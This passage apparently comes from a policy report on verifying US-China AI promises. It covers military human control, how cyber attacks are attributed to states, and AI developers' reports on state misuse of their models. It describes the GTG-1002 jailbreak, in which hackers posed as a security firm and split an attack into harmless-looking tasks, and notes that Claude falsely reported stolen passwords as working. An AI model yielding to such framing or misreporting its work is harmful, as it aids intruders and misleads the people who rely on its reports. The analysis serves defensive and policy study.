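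*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the American think tank the Jamestown Foundation, counted dozens of such procurement documents in six months, more than Reuters had seen and could verify. Even dozens are few on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. The foundation called adoption "nascent" and also found signs of testing. Some pilot projects were under way, and a senior aircraft designer said his team was using DeepSeek in its research, which is very different from using it to choose targets.

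Unlike tenders, Chinese military journals include debate about how far to trust AI. The Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese defence researchers who warn that a smaller DeepSeek model sometimes makes unstable or dangerous suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others fear that chains of automated reasoning could erode human oversight, and even institutions that favour the technology want measures to preserve human authority. This debate offers American analysts some reassurance, but the researchers do not write the PLA's orders, and some work for institutes that would gain from wider adoption.

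The PLA might rely on its software more than other armies do, because it doubts the judgement of its own officers and, Probasco and colleagues suggest, sees decision-support systems as a remedy. That motive could reasonably make an analyst more suspicious, but it falls well short of establishing a violation. Even proof that every Chinese headquarters used such a system daily would be compatible with the promise of human control, which allows software to advise as long as a person decides.

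### What China can learn about the United States

A Chinese analyst studying the United States has much more to read. Congress votes on military spending in public, its committees question officers in open hearings, and companies advertise the contracts they win. The press adds more, and reports about the Pentagon prompted the Chinese defence ministry's March statement on human control. The PLA has requested tools to gather foreign policy changes, laboratory research and think-tank reports, to translate English audio and video as it streams, and to recognise the voices of important leaders. According to The Decoder, some PLA projects resemble two publicly announced Pentagon programmes, Replicator, which aimed to field large numbers of autonomous drones, and CJADC2, which links the sensors and commanders of all the services.

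American officials have long seen this openness as a handicap. In 1969 Captain John Meceda, who followed the arms control discussions for the NRO, warned that a ban on testing multiple warheads would stop the United States but not the Soviet Union, because Congress would not pay for secret tests and Soviet leaders faced no such obstacle. The argument is weaker for AI. Missile tests need approved funding, but removing the step at which an officer confirms an attack may cost almost nothing and needs no vote. China can therefore take less assurance about AI from American budgets than the Soviet Union could about missiles.

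The American public record also has gaps. In 1969 the United States kept the existence of its reconnaissance satellites secret, and it still classifies the number and cost of some signals intelligence satellites it planned then. China would be unwise to assume that congressional testimony covers every American use of AI.

Openness can also produce more suspicion without better evidence. Suppose, again for illustration, that the prior probability of a violation is 10% on each side. The American public record would raise an alarm in 40% of real violations, but ambitious speeches and programme names would also raise one in 20% of innocent cases. For the more closed Chinese record, the figures are 10% and 5%. An alarm about either country would raise the probability of a violation to about 18%, but the Chinese analyst would face four times as many alarms as the American one. The absence of an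 alarm would lower the probability to about 7.7% for the United States and 9.5% for China.

Each government could conclude from this that the promise is unfair to it. The United States runs a greater risk that its own press will expose a violation, while China has to interpret a steady flow of alarming American statements even though the United States may be keeping its word. China can also easily reduce its public record further, as the disappearance of the procurement requests illustrates, whatever the reason for it.

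### Nuclear command

The human-control promise covers a decision to use nuclear weapons. Satellites can photograph missile silos, bomber bases and submarines in port, and interception might detect a burst of coded messages after a warning. These are signs of how ready the forces are, not of how a launch decision is made. Even if an American service managed to read a Chinese launch order, the text would probably not reveal whether a person or software had written it, because either would have to use the correct form and valid codes for a missile crew to obey.

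If crews in an exercise repeatedly waited twenty minutes for an order, that would suggest someone was deliberating, but it would be weak evidence because planners can script any delay. Public documents are almost useless here. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems in their collection, which excludes classified documents, where anything about nuclear launch software would surely be. China has the same difficulty with American budgets, because a sum for modernising nuclear communications does not show what the software is allowed to do without a person.

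Outsiders also cannot see what informs the order. A leader may keep the promise by deciding personally, and still do so after a program has reported that an attack is under way. The PLA has requested systems that would predict international crises from public information and help commanders plan a response. If such a system misinterpreted an American exercise, satellites could not detect the error.

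Whatever confidence the two governments have in each other over nuclear launch therefore comes mainly from their leaders' interest in keeping that decision for themselves. An analyst who for that reason starts with a 2% probability of a violation should probably still be near 2% after studying every available photograph and intercept.

### Reading the rules from inside a network

A hacker in the right network could get far better evidence than this. Armed forces write down their rules of engagement, which state when a unit may use force and who must approve it. A targeting system may also have a setting that requires an officer's confirmation, and it may record the time of each approval. An intruder who copied the rules, the setting and a month of these records would have direct evidence on whether a person had to decide and how long that person took. Because the evidence would come from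 the state's own military network, there would be little doubt about who was responsible. Baker and colleagues argue that intelligence work of this kind could help check every part of an agreement on large-scale AI, and that a state may be able to do it alone.

Espionage is the best case for verification from outside, and a serious one. States have broken into each other's networks for decades, and one good source in a headquarters could reveal more than satellite pictures. A leader with such access might know privately whether a rival was keeping its promise.

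A hacker who read a rival's rules of engagement would struggle to convince anyone else of what they said. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty of third-party verification among the main weaknesses of intelligence work. If the hacker published the stolen file, the rival would learn which network to repair and could call the file a forgery. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, anticipated a similar problem in May 1969. He proposed an open satellite system, used only for verification, so that the United States could challenge violations in public even when it had first discovered them by secret means. The government did not accept the proposal. For rules of engagement, no comparable public source would confirm what the hacker had read.

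The evidence also goes out of date quickly. According to The Space Review, when American planners estimated the cost of monitoring missile defences, they assumed that photographing built-up areas twice every six months would be enough to search for mobile launchers. But an army can rewrite its rules of engagement overnight, and a hacker who reads them in peacetime may miss a separate wartime version on a network he has not reached. To rely on this source, a government would need to keep its access during a crisis, when the rival would be searching hardest for intruders.

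The file may even have been planted. In one request, the PLA sought a defence system that would use "network deception" and honeypots, which are decoys that lure intruders so that defenders can study them. A state that expected intruders could leave reassuring rules for them to find.

Infiltrating nuclear command systems carries a further danger, because the access that lets an intruder read a system may also let him disable it. If a Chinese officer found American code in a launch network, or an American officer found Chinese code, neither could safely tell whether it was there to check a promise or to prevent retaliation. In a crisis, either might assume the worst, and the attempt to verify human control could push a government towards using its weapons before it lost them.

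## Tracing AI-enabled cyber attacks to a state

A government checking the infrastructure promise, which forbids AI-run intrusions into civilian utilities, has an advantage, because investigators can examine the traces of an intrusion on the victim's own machines without the rival's consent. Their work is called attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act and which state, if any, is responsible for it. When the promise is about AI, the word covers three questions:

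- Which machines and which people carried out the intrusion?
- Which state, if any, was responsible for them?
- Did AI do the work that the promise forbids it to do?

Companies and governments have often identified the operators behind a cyber attack and the state responsible. The security scholar Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that attribution is tedious but that, contrary to conventional wisdom, investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. Whether the attackers used AI is a newer question, and the methods for identifying a state do little to answer it.

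### From a machine to a government

Investigators begin with what the intruder left on the victim's computers. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a survey of attacks, they usually first study the intruder's techniques, any malware (hostile software), and what the attack did. They then look for the infrastructure behind the attack, such as the servers that sent the malware its instructions. Finally, they combine these findings with what government and industry know about the attacker's likely aims.

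*Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye of hacking groups with suspected links to China, lists the clues in more detail. A tool that anyone can download is weak evidence of who used it, while a tool that analysts have seen in only one earlier set of break-ins strongly suggests that the same group is responsible. Malware may contain language settings or the names of folders on its developer's computer. The hours when intruders are active can suggest a time zone, though Beijing shares its time zone with Singapore, Manila and Perth. The choice of victims can suggest a motive. An intruder who ignores a company's bank accounts and copies its radar designs may well be working for a government.

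FireEye wrote that it never had a "smoking gun" and relied on many clues gathered over time. Analysts use such clues to sort intrusions into groups, each of which they believe to be the work of one team. Recognising a group is easier than identifying its employer. FireEye had strong indications that the 72 groups in its study operated from China or supported Chinese interests, but it doubted that the Chinese government directed them all to the same degree. It thought that China's hackers included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

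Secret intelligence can sometimes connect a hacking group to the government that employs it. In 2018 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into a Russian hacking group's network and a security camera that filmed people entering its office. Evidence like this can link an intrusion to a particular government employee, but a government that publishes it usually loses the source.

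The last step is political. Rid and Buchanan (2015), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into a tactical level (how an intrusion worked), an operational level (what kind of operation it belonged to) and a strategic level (who was responsible and why). They argue that attribution "is what states make of it" and is more than a technical problem with a fixed solution. A government has to decide whether it is sure enough, what consequences an accusation will have and how much evidence to show. Investigators have no standard method or common scale of confidence, so "high confidence" may mean a different probability at a security company than at an intelligence agency.

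### The false flag at the 2018 Olympics

Attackers can also plant false clues. On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer disabled computers that the organisers relied on. The Wi-Fi failed, the Games' website went down and some spectators could not print their tickets. Analysts found code that resembled the tools of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups, and they disagreed about which country was responsible.

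The most precise clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools add a block of data to each program they build, which records the versions of the tools used. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that this block in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. But the block recorded tools from the late 1990s, while the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out. Someone had copied the block from the North Korean malware to mislead investigators.

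Kaspersky's discovery weakened the case against North Korea but did not identify the forger. American officials had already told the Washington Post anonymously that Russian military intelligence was responsible. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one. Russia denied involvement.

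FireEye argued in 2016 that human error often exposes false flags. Olympic Destroyer supports this, but the public can know only about the false flags that failed. If the forger had matched the block to the rest of the program, many analysts might still believe that North Korea attacked the Games.

### What a victim can see of AI

A victim may first notice an intruder's speed. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated between April and June 2026. An attacker, apparently seeking money, took over an organisation's cloud computers and installed a group of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks. From there, the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials from third parties in less than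 six hours. Google's analysts found that the agents managed the search for weaknesses, fixed problems as they arose and switched between internet addresses without human help.

The agents' ability to fix problems is a better sign of AI use than their speed, because simple scripts can be just as fast. A script that meets an unexpected error usually stops or repeats itself, and a person usually needs at least a minute to work out what went wrong. An intruder who repeatedly responds to unexpected errors with sensible new commands within seconds is probably using a model. The victim needs detailed logs to see this, and an attacker can hide it by slowing the agents down. Switching addresses also makes it harder for any one victim to see how large the campaign is.

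Investigators could look for the agents' instructions on the machines of the organisation that unwillingly hosted them, whereas the campaign's other victims would have seen only traffic from a legitimate company's address. Google's analysts also found an exposed server, belonging to a different operation, that held instruction files for AI agents and later a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and access keys. Files like these are the best evidence a defender can hope for, but defenders usually find them because the attacker was careless.

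Some malware queries a language model while it runs, which leaves a different kind of trace. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a program called PROMPTSTEAL, which APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used against Ukraine. Ukraine's government cyber response team, CERT-UA, reported it under another name. PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator while it sent requests to a language model over the internet and ran the commands it received to collect the victim's documents. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The requests were part of the program, so analysts could read what the attackers had asked for.

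Google therefore had answers to all three questions about PROMPTSTEAL, but the attack would probably not have violated the infrastructure promise even if the target had been a power company. The promise covers intrusions in which software chooses the steps, whereas here a person had written the requests in advance and the model only turned them into commands. The model was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so anyone who took its origin as a clue to where the attacker came from would have suspected the wrong country.

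Google could establish that another program, HONESTCUE, used AI, but could not identify the attacker. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains that the malware used Google's Gemini model to write part of its code, then ran that code in memory without saving it to disk. Google could not link HONESTCUE to any known group and suspected one person or a small team with limited skills.

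A third kind of evidence is the style of the attacker's code. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported "high confidence" that criminals had used a model to help find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Their script had a textbook layout, many explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. Malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations contained comments stating that blocks of its code did nothing. Another program checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, probably to look harmless. In September 2025, Microsoft used its own AI tool to help analyse the code in a phishing campaign and judged that AI had probably written it, partly because it was more elaborate and wordy than what a human programmer would normally write.

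These are expert opinions, and Google expressed its confidence in words rather than as a measured error rate. To measure one, researchers would have to test the method on attack code whose authors they already knew, including code by people who write tidily and comment too much. Until someone does this, nobody can say how often such people would cause false alarms.

Even perfect detection of AI-written code would not show that AI had run the attack, because a person can write a tool with a model's help and then use it by hand. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, investigators can expect to find traces of AI even in attacks that people run themselves.

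Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that AI ran a deliberate intrusion, as in the earlier example of the Chinese water company. The figures in this table are also invented, but they show how much the kind of evidence matters.

| Evidence found | Chance of finding it if AI ran the intrusion | Chance if a person ran it | Probability that AI ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that looks AI-written | 80% | 50% | about 62% |
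| An agent's instruction file | 10% | 0.5% | about 95% |

An instruction file would nearly settle the question, but in this example investigators would miss it in nine out of ten AI-run intrusions. They would find suspicious code far more often but would learn little from it.

Style is also easier to fake than the data block in Olympic Destroyer. A state could frame a rival for breaking a promise about AI by adding a few helpful comments to code that its own officers had written, or hide its own use of AI by deleting such comments.

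AI also makes it harder to identify the state. Defenders have long recognised phishing messages by their poor grammar and awkward phrasing, but models now remove these signs, according to Google's February report. The same mistakes could also hint at the writer's native language. Agents can work through the night, so an operation's hours reveal less about where its operators live. Attackers' tools are becoming less distinctive as well. Google found a suspected Chinese group using Hexstrike, an open-source AI hacking tool, against a Japanese technology company, and found the same tool inside a service sold to criminals.

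The evidence on how much attackers leave to AI has changed quickly. In September 2026, Google's analysts had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a new edition of its tracker, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, the tracker described a system that found and exploited software flaws without a person in the loop and had links to activity against French websites. Hultquist said attackers were still mostly targeting known weaknesses, but much faster and on a larger scale. The victim of such an attack may therefore find the same kind of break-in a human hacker would have left.

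### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The closest real test of using attribution to check a commitment about use began on 25 September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or "knowingly support" others who did. The promise covered only theft for that purpose and did not ban other hacking, even spying on companies for national security. The two governments had to check each other's compliance by investigating break-ins.

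FireEye's study, published nine months later, was the best-known public attempt to do so. It covered early 2013 to mid-2016 and found that the 72 groups had broken into victims' networks 262 times, including 182 times in the United States. FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), American security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

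But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye gave several possible reasons. Xi was centralising the armed forces' hacking units and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. Security companies had been exposing Chinese operations since 2013. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and it threatened sanctions in 2015. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, but thought China might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment during the trip.

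This timing means the promise cannot have caused the whole decline, but it may have had some effect, because intrusions might have risen again without it. To find out, analysts would have needed to know what orders the groups received, which they could not learn from the number of intrusions.

The count was also uncertain. FireEye could see only the intrusions that its customers and its own investigations revealed, so the count could also have fallen because intruders had become better at hiding. The blog emptywheel pointed out that the study did not show where the decline had occurred, and that the recent figures might rise as companies discovered hacks that had started months or years earlier.

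Another problem was that FireEye counted break-ins, while the promise concerned how the thief used the stolen data. In March 2016, a group that had broken into an American technology company was still gathering files on navigation software, which could help an army, a commercial competitor or both. FireEye acknowledged that it could not classify such cases with certainty without seeing how the data were used. An analyst interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Chinese cyber spies target Asian neighbors* saw the same difficulty with Japanese and South Korean conglomerates, because many of their products have military uses.

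In 2016, a senior US official quoted in NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US* was not ready to declare that China was fully complying with its 2015 promise. In December 2018, the Justice Department charged two Chinese citizens with taking part in a hacking campaign from about 2006 to 2018, in association with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said China had broken the promise. China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of fabricating facts and denied that the Chinese government had ever taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets.

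Several explanations fit this record. China may have kept its promise for a time and abandoned it as relations with the United States worsened. Its army may have cut back on conspicuous hacking during the reorganisation while the intelligence ministry carried on more discreetly. Or the government may never have changed its policy, and its hackers may just have become harder to catch. The American finding of 2018 supports the claim that commercial theft took place after the promise, but it does little to explain the decline that preceded the finding. More than three years passed between the promise and the formal accusation.

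China had to judge American conduct under the same promise. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had revealed extensive American cyber spying in 2013, and FireEye thought his disclosures had weakened Washington's position. China now makes detailed accusations of its own. In April 2025, police in the northern city of Harbin named three alleged NSA officers and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province, including energy and water systems. An outside government would need access to the Chinese victims' machines to check these accusations, and China would need access to American machines to check FireEye's count.

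### A known state and an unknown method

In the Harbin case, China accused both a state and individual officers of attacking utilities, which are attacks of the kind the infrastructure promise covers. But if the promise had been in force, China would also have had to show that software, rather than the officers, chose and carried out the steps of the attacks.

ITPro reported that a group with links to China recently broke into US medical facilities and ran its own AI model on cloud computers it had taken over. Such a model need not contact an outside AI service, so the victims could not look for that contact as a sign of AI use. The model might have been choosing the next step of the intrusion or only sorting stolen documents, and its presence alone does not show which. The United States would also have to argue that a hospital counts as a utility.

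| Case | Who was responsible | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | A group backed by the Russian government | Turned prewritten requests into commands |
| HONESTCUE | Unknown, probably one person or a small team | Wrote part of the malware |
| Six-hour credential theft | Apparently criminals | Ran much of the operation |
| US medical facilities | A group with links to China | Unclear |

None of these cases links a state to an intrusion that AI clearly ran. That may be because states still prefer to keep their own operators in charge, or because investigators usually see AI's role clearly only when attackers leave their tools exposed. The company that hosts a model may have logs that settle what role AI played, but the victim does not control them.

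The Chinese water company's investigators, who initially estimated a 32% probability that the United States had broken its promise, would face the same difficulty. Finding code that looked AI-generated would raise the probability to about 39%, if their other estimates stayed the same. Finding an AI agent's instruction file would raise it to about 60%, but they would be unlikely to find one. If the United States had instead promised not to break into civilian utilities by any means, the investigators would not have to show that AI was used, and their existing evidence would put the probability of a violation at 63%.

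## AI developers' reports on state misuse of their models

A company that hosts a model can read the instructions users give it, which investigators cannot get from satellite images or from the victim of an attack. OpenAI (which develops ChatGPT), Anthropic (which develops Claude) and Google investigate misuse of their models and publish accounts of selected cases.

A developer's records can include the user's requests (prompts), the model's answers, the time of each, and account details such as the internet address and means of payment. Users often disguise the account details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes users who did so with virtual private networks (VPNs), foreign phone numbers and stolen payment cards. Some users in Iran, where Anthropic blocks access, reached Claude through VPNs but then repeatedly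 told it their location, institution and job.

People also consult a model before they act, so Anthropic may see a propaganda campaign while its organisers are still choosing their targets. A social media company usually sees one when the posts are already circulating. Anthropic cannot see what happens after the campaign goes live, so its investigators have to search the internet or ask other companies to find out whether the posts appeared and whether anyone read them.

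### From a flagged account to a named state

A case can start when an automated filter flags a conversation or when the developer receives a tip. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse, which it found through automated safeguards and staff investigations. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner, led Anthropic to a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who had Claude write pro-Russian material for a local radio station and remove anything that made the text look machine-written. The project's researchers independently confirmed who was involved.

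Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same people by comparing servers, working methods and reused instructions. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. A French advertising agency ran about 70 invented news sites that looked independent, but all shared the same hosting, which Anthropic traced to a single account.

The developer can then compare the model's answers with what appeared in public. A post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, matched Claude's text exactly. Such a match is far better evidence that AI wrote something than an expert's opinion of its style.

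Identifying the state behind the misuse is harder. Investigators rely on what users disclose, on letterheads in the documents users upload or request, and on public records about the people involved. In one case, a user's standing instructions to Claude listed senior officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the intended recipients of the work.

The person using a model can also be someone other than the account holder. Hackers steal API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid account, and their activity then appears to come from the key's owner. One Claude account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

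Finally, the company bans the accounts, improves its filters and shares its findings with governments, other companies and sometimes the victims. A ban stops the misuse on those accounts, but it also means the company can no longer observe them. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. Someone checking a state's promise might prefer that the company keep watching, but it can hardly do that while people are using its model to attack someone.

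### The GTG-1002 case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its model write and run programs. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people who misuse AI.

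According to Anthropic, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data.

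Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. According to a shorter account by Anthropic, people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. They decided, for example, whether to go from studying a network to breaking into it, and which data to take. Over ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

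If this account is right, a state was behind an intrusion that AI largely ran. None of the cases that investigators had reconstructed from victims' machines had both features. The intrusion still might not have violated the infrastructure promise, because none of the kinds of target that Anthropic listed is clearly a utility, and the hackers approved the decisive steps as well as setting the aim.

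The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic did not explain what it had counted. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The person's share of the time was about 3% to 4%, well below the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributed to people. Counting commands or decisions would give another figure, so a promise about whether a person or an AI "runs" an intrusion would have to specify how to measure their shares of the work.

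Claude's reports on its own work were sometimes false. They listed passwords as obtained that did not work, and presented public information as a secret discovery. A genuine log can therefore contain a false report of a successful break-in, and investigators can determine whether it happened only by examining the victim's machines. Anthropic said it had validated the successful intrusions but did not explain how.

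Outsiders could check little of this. Anthropic named no victims and listed no internet addresses or code samples that would have helped other security teams look for the same group. It had "high confidence" that the Chinese state had sponsored the attack, but offered almost no evidence beyond describing the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. AI CERTs, a company that sells training in AI, mentioned unnamed researchers who urged caution because so little had been independently validated. Anthropic also corrected its shorter account the day after publication. It had claimed that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but at the peak Claude made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Nobody outside the company had the logs that would have revealed the error.

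Doubts about the state's role have since grown. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. The report described a group in Changsha, China, that included two undergraduates and used swarms of AI agents to target about fifty organisations, some of them foreign governments.

A company has good reasons to withhold details, since naming victims can harm them and explaining how a filter works helps future attackers. But Anthropic now publishes more than it did about GTG-1002. Its September 2026 report lists internet domains, addresses or account names for many of the cases. Other investigators can use these to confirm that an operation existed, but not what Claude did in it.

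An accused government also needs specific facts that it can disprove or explain, and the GTG-1002 report gave China almost none. China has long rejected American hacking charges, as it did in 2018.

### Which states the companies name

OpenAI usually attributes misuse to a country without attributing it to that country's government. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" supposedly based in Israel. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign of Russian. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copies of other people's work. It could not determine how the users in Russia were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

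OpenAI's next report, on 8 October, covered one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Iranian operation published almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI thought a firm working for hire was probably responsible, but could not identify it. OpenAI's reports also often cover Chinese operations. Four of the ten cases in the June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) probably originated in China. A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) added two more groups of accounts.

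| Report | Country | Use | How the company worded the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | China | Intrusions at about 30 organisations | State-sponsored, with "high confidence" |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | UAE | Fake accounts and ghost-written UN testimony | Linked to government officials "with high confidence" |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | China | Recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Government-aligned; "low confidence" that a contractor ran it |
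| OpenAI, June 2026 | China | Comments on data centres and tariffs | "likely originating from China" |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Russia | Promoting a sham institute | "very likely originated in Russia" |
| KJZZ on OpenAI, October 2026 | Iran | Articles by invented journalists | Consistent with a firm for hire, not identified |
| Google, February 2026 | None | Malware that had Gemini write part of its code | Probably one person or a small team |

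Google's trackers cover both misuse of its Gemini model and break-ins that its security staff investigate, so a listed case may not involve Gemini. One of Microsoft's reports on hackers offers a rare cross-check on another company's findings. Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group used Claude to help attack hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi. Microsoft had published its own description of the same technique in July 2026, which supports Anthropic's claim that the attacks took place but not its account of Claude's part in them.

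### Whose misuse comes to light

These companies have interests in what they report. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese AI companies, all of them competitors, of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI described a network of fake accounts that had targeted the company itself by spreading a false story about stolen ChatGPT data. It also treated Chinese comments against American data centres, which OpenAI needs, as an attack on "a foundation of US technological leadership". OpenAI did acknowledge that public concerns about data centres were sincere and that the campaign had not visibly spread beyond the campaign's own accounts.

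National loyalty also influences these reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described the company's disclosures as support for efforts by "U.S. and allied governments" to prevent abuse by adversaries. Governments also receive material that the public may not see. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reported that OpenAI shared information on both of its October cases with the relevant authorities.

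Developers sometimes publish findings that embarrass close US partners, such as the UAE. Anthropic also named commercial operators in France and Turkey, but it attributed none of the nine influence operations in its September report to the US government. After press reports, Microsoft reviewed how the Israeli military used its services, a rare case of a company examining a US ally's armed forces.

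Part of this imbalance comes from the companies' rules on access and would exist even if their investigators were neutral. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran, so an official there breaks its rules by logging in, and a disguised location is a reason to investigate. An American official may be an ordinary customer, and the American armed forces can run private copies of a model that produce no logs for the developer's investigators.

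Suppose, for illustration, that the reports would reveal 30% of Chinese violations of a promise but only 2% of American ones, and that false alarms are negligible. Suppose also that each government starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the other is breaking the promise. If the reports show no violations by either country, the American estimate falls to about 7.2%, but the Chinese estimate falls only to about 9.8%, so Beijing learns almost nothing.

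None of the large Chinese developers appears to publish a comparable series of reports, though they may well have the material for one. Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One request came from someone working with a Russian defence agency's data, and another from a user with probable links to the PLA who was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. If the accusation is true, the two companies had these requests on their own systems. China's government might obtain such records privately. But if an American agency misused a Chinese model, other countries would probably hear of it only if Beijing chose to tell them, and few would believe it without seeing the logs.

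### Why fewer cases may not mean less misuse

Users banned by one developer can switch to another developer's model. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a growing number of users who appeared to combine several models. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write instructions for videos that the operation apparently meant to produce with another company's model. In such cases, each developer sees only part of the work.

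Some users leave few or no records with any developer. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant did not affect it. A Chinese military researcher who built targeting software with Claude also ran a separate model on an internal network. The covert platform for virologists used a "zero data retention" service, meaning that the provider does not keep customers' conversations.

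Suppose 100 covert campaigns use AI in a year. Sixty use hosted American models, and the developers catch half of those, so they report 30 cases. The next year, 40 of the 60 switch to privately run copies of models. The developers again catch half of the remaining 20, so they report 10. Reported cases fall by two-thirds even though the number of campaigns hasn't changed.

A government could easily mistake a fall in reported cases for compliance, especially soon after a summit. The fall could also mean that campaigns had stopped using hosted models, and developers cannot measure how many still use them. A rise would be ambiguous too, because it could result from better filters or more investigators. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish based on how notable and new they are, so their number does not measure misuse even on its own service.

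A state's absence from one company's report is little evidence that it isn't misusing AI models. None of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report came from China, but during the same period OpenAI found two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that targeted Americans.

### Testing the influence promise

Those two groups would be an obvious place to start an inquiry under the influence promise, which bans AI-run covert propaganda. One group wrote comments and made images blaming data centres for families' higher electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs and asked ChatGPT to include Trump in the content but leave out Xi.

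OpenAI found posts from these campaigns on X, so it is fairly well established that the campaigns took place. OpenAI can also see from its logs what the model did. According to its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users asked ChatGPT for social media posts, code to automate logins and manage activity on several platforms, and help with their work reports. It is less clear whether AI "ran" the campaigns as the promise uses the word, because people may still have decided what to post and when.

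Developers' reports are weakest on who was responsible for the misuse. An operation described as "likely originating from China" could be the work of a ministry, a contractor or a private company hoping to impress officials. OpenAI noticed that one account had shared images from an earlier Chinese operation, but judged this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection" between the two.

Suppose American investigators are 95% sure that a covert campaign took place, 70% sure that AI ran it if it did, and 50% sure that the Chinese state was behind it if both are true. The probability of a violation is then about 33%, almost the same as in the water company example. The most useful new evidence here would be about the state's responsibility, rather than about AI as in that example. Raising the AI figure to 95% would increase the probability of a violation only to 45%, whereas raising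 the figure for state responsibility to 90% would increase it to 60%.

Anthropic found evidence of that kind in the UAE case, where the user's instructions named the officials who were to receive the work. The same user ran about 300 fake accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. However, a person directed the campaign. Anthropic found no state behind the most automated operation, the Bangladeshi one, in which one program requested fake stories in fixed batches and another scheduled the videos up to a month ahead.

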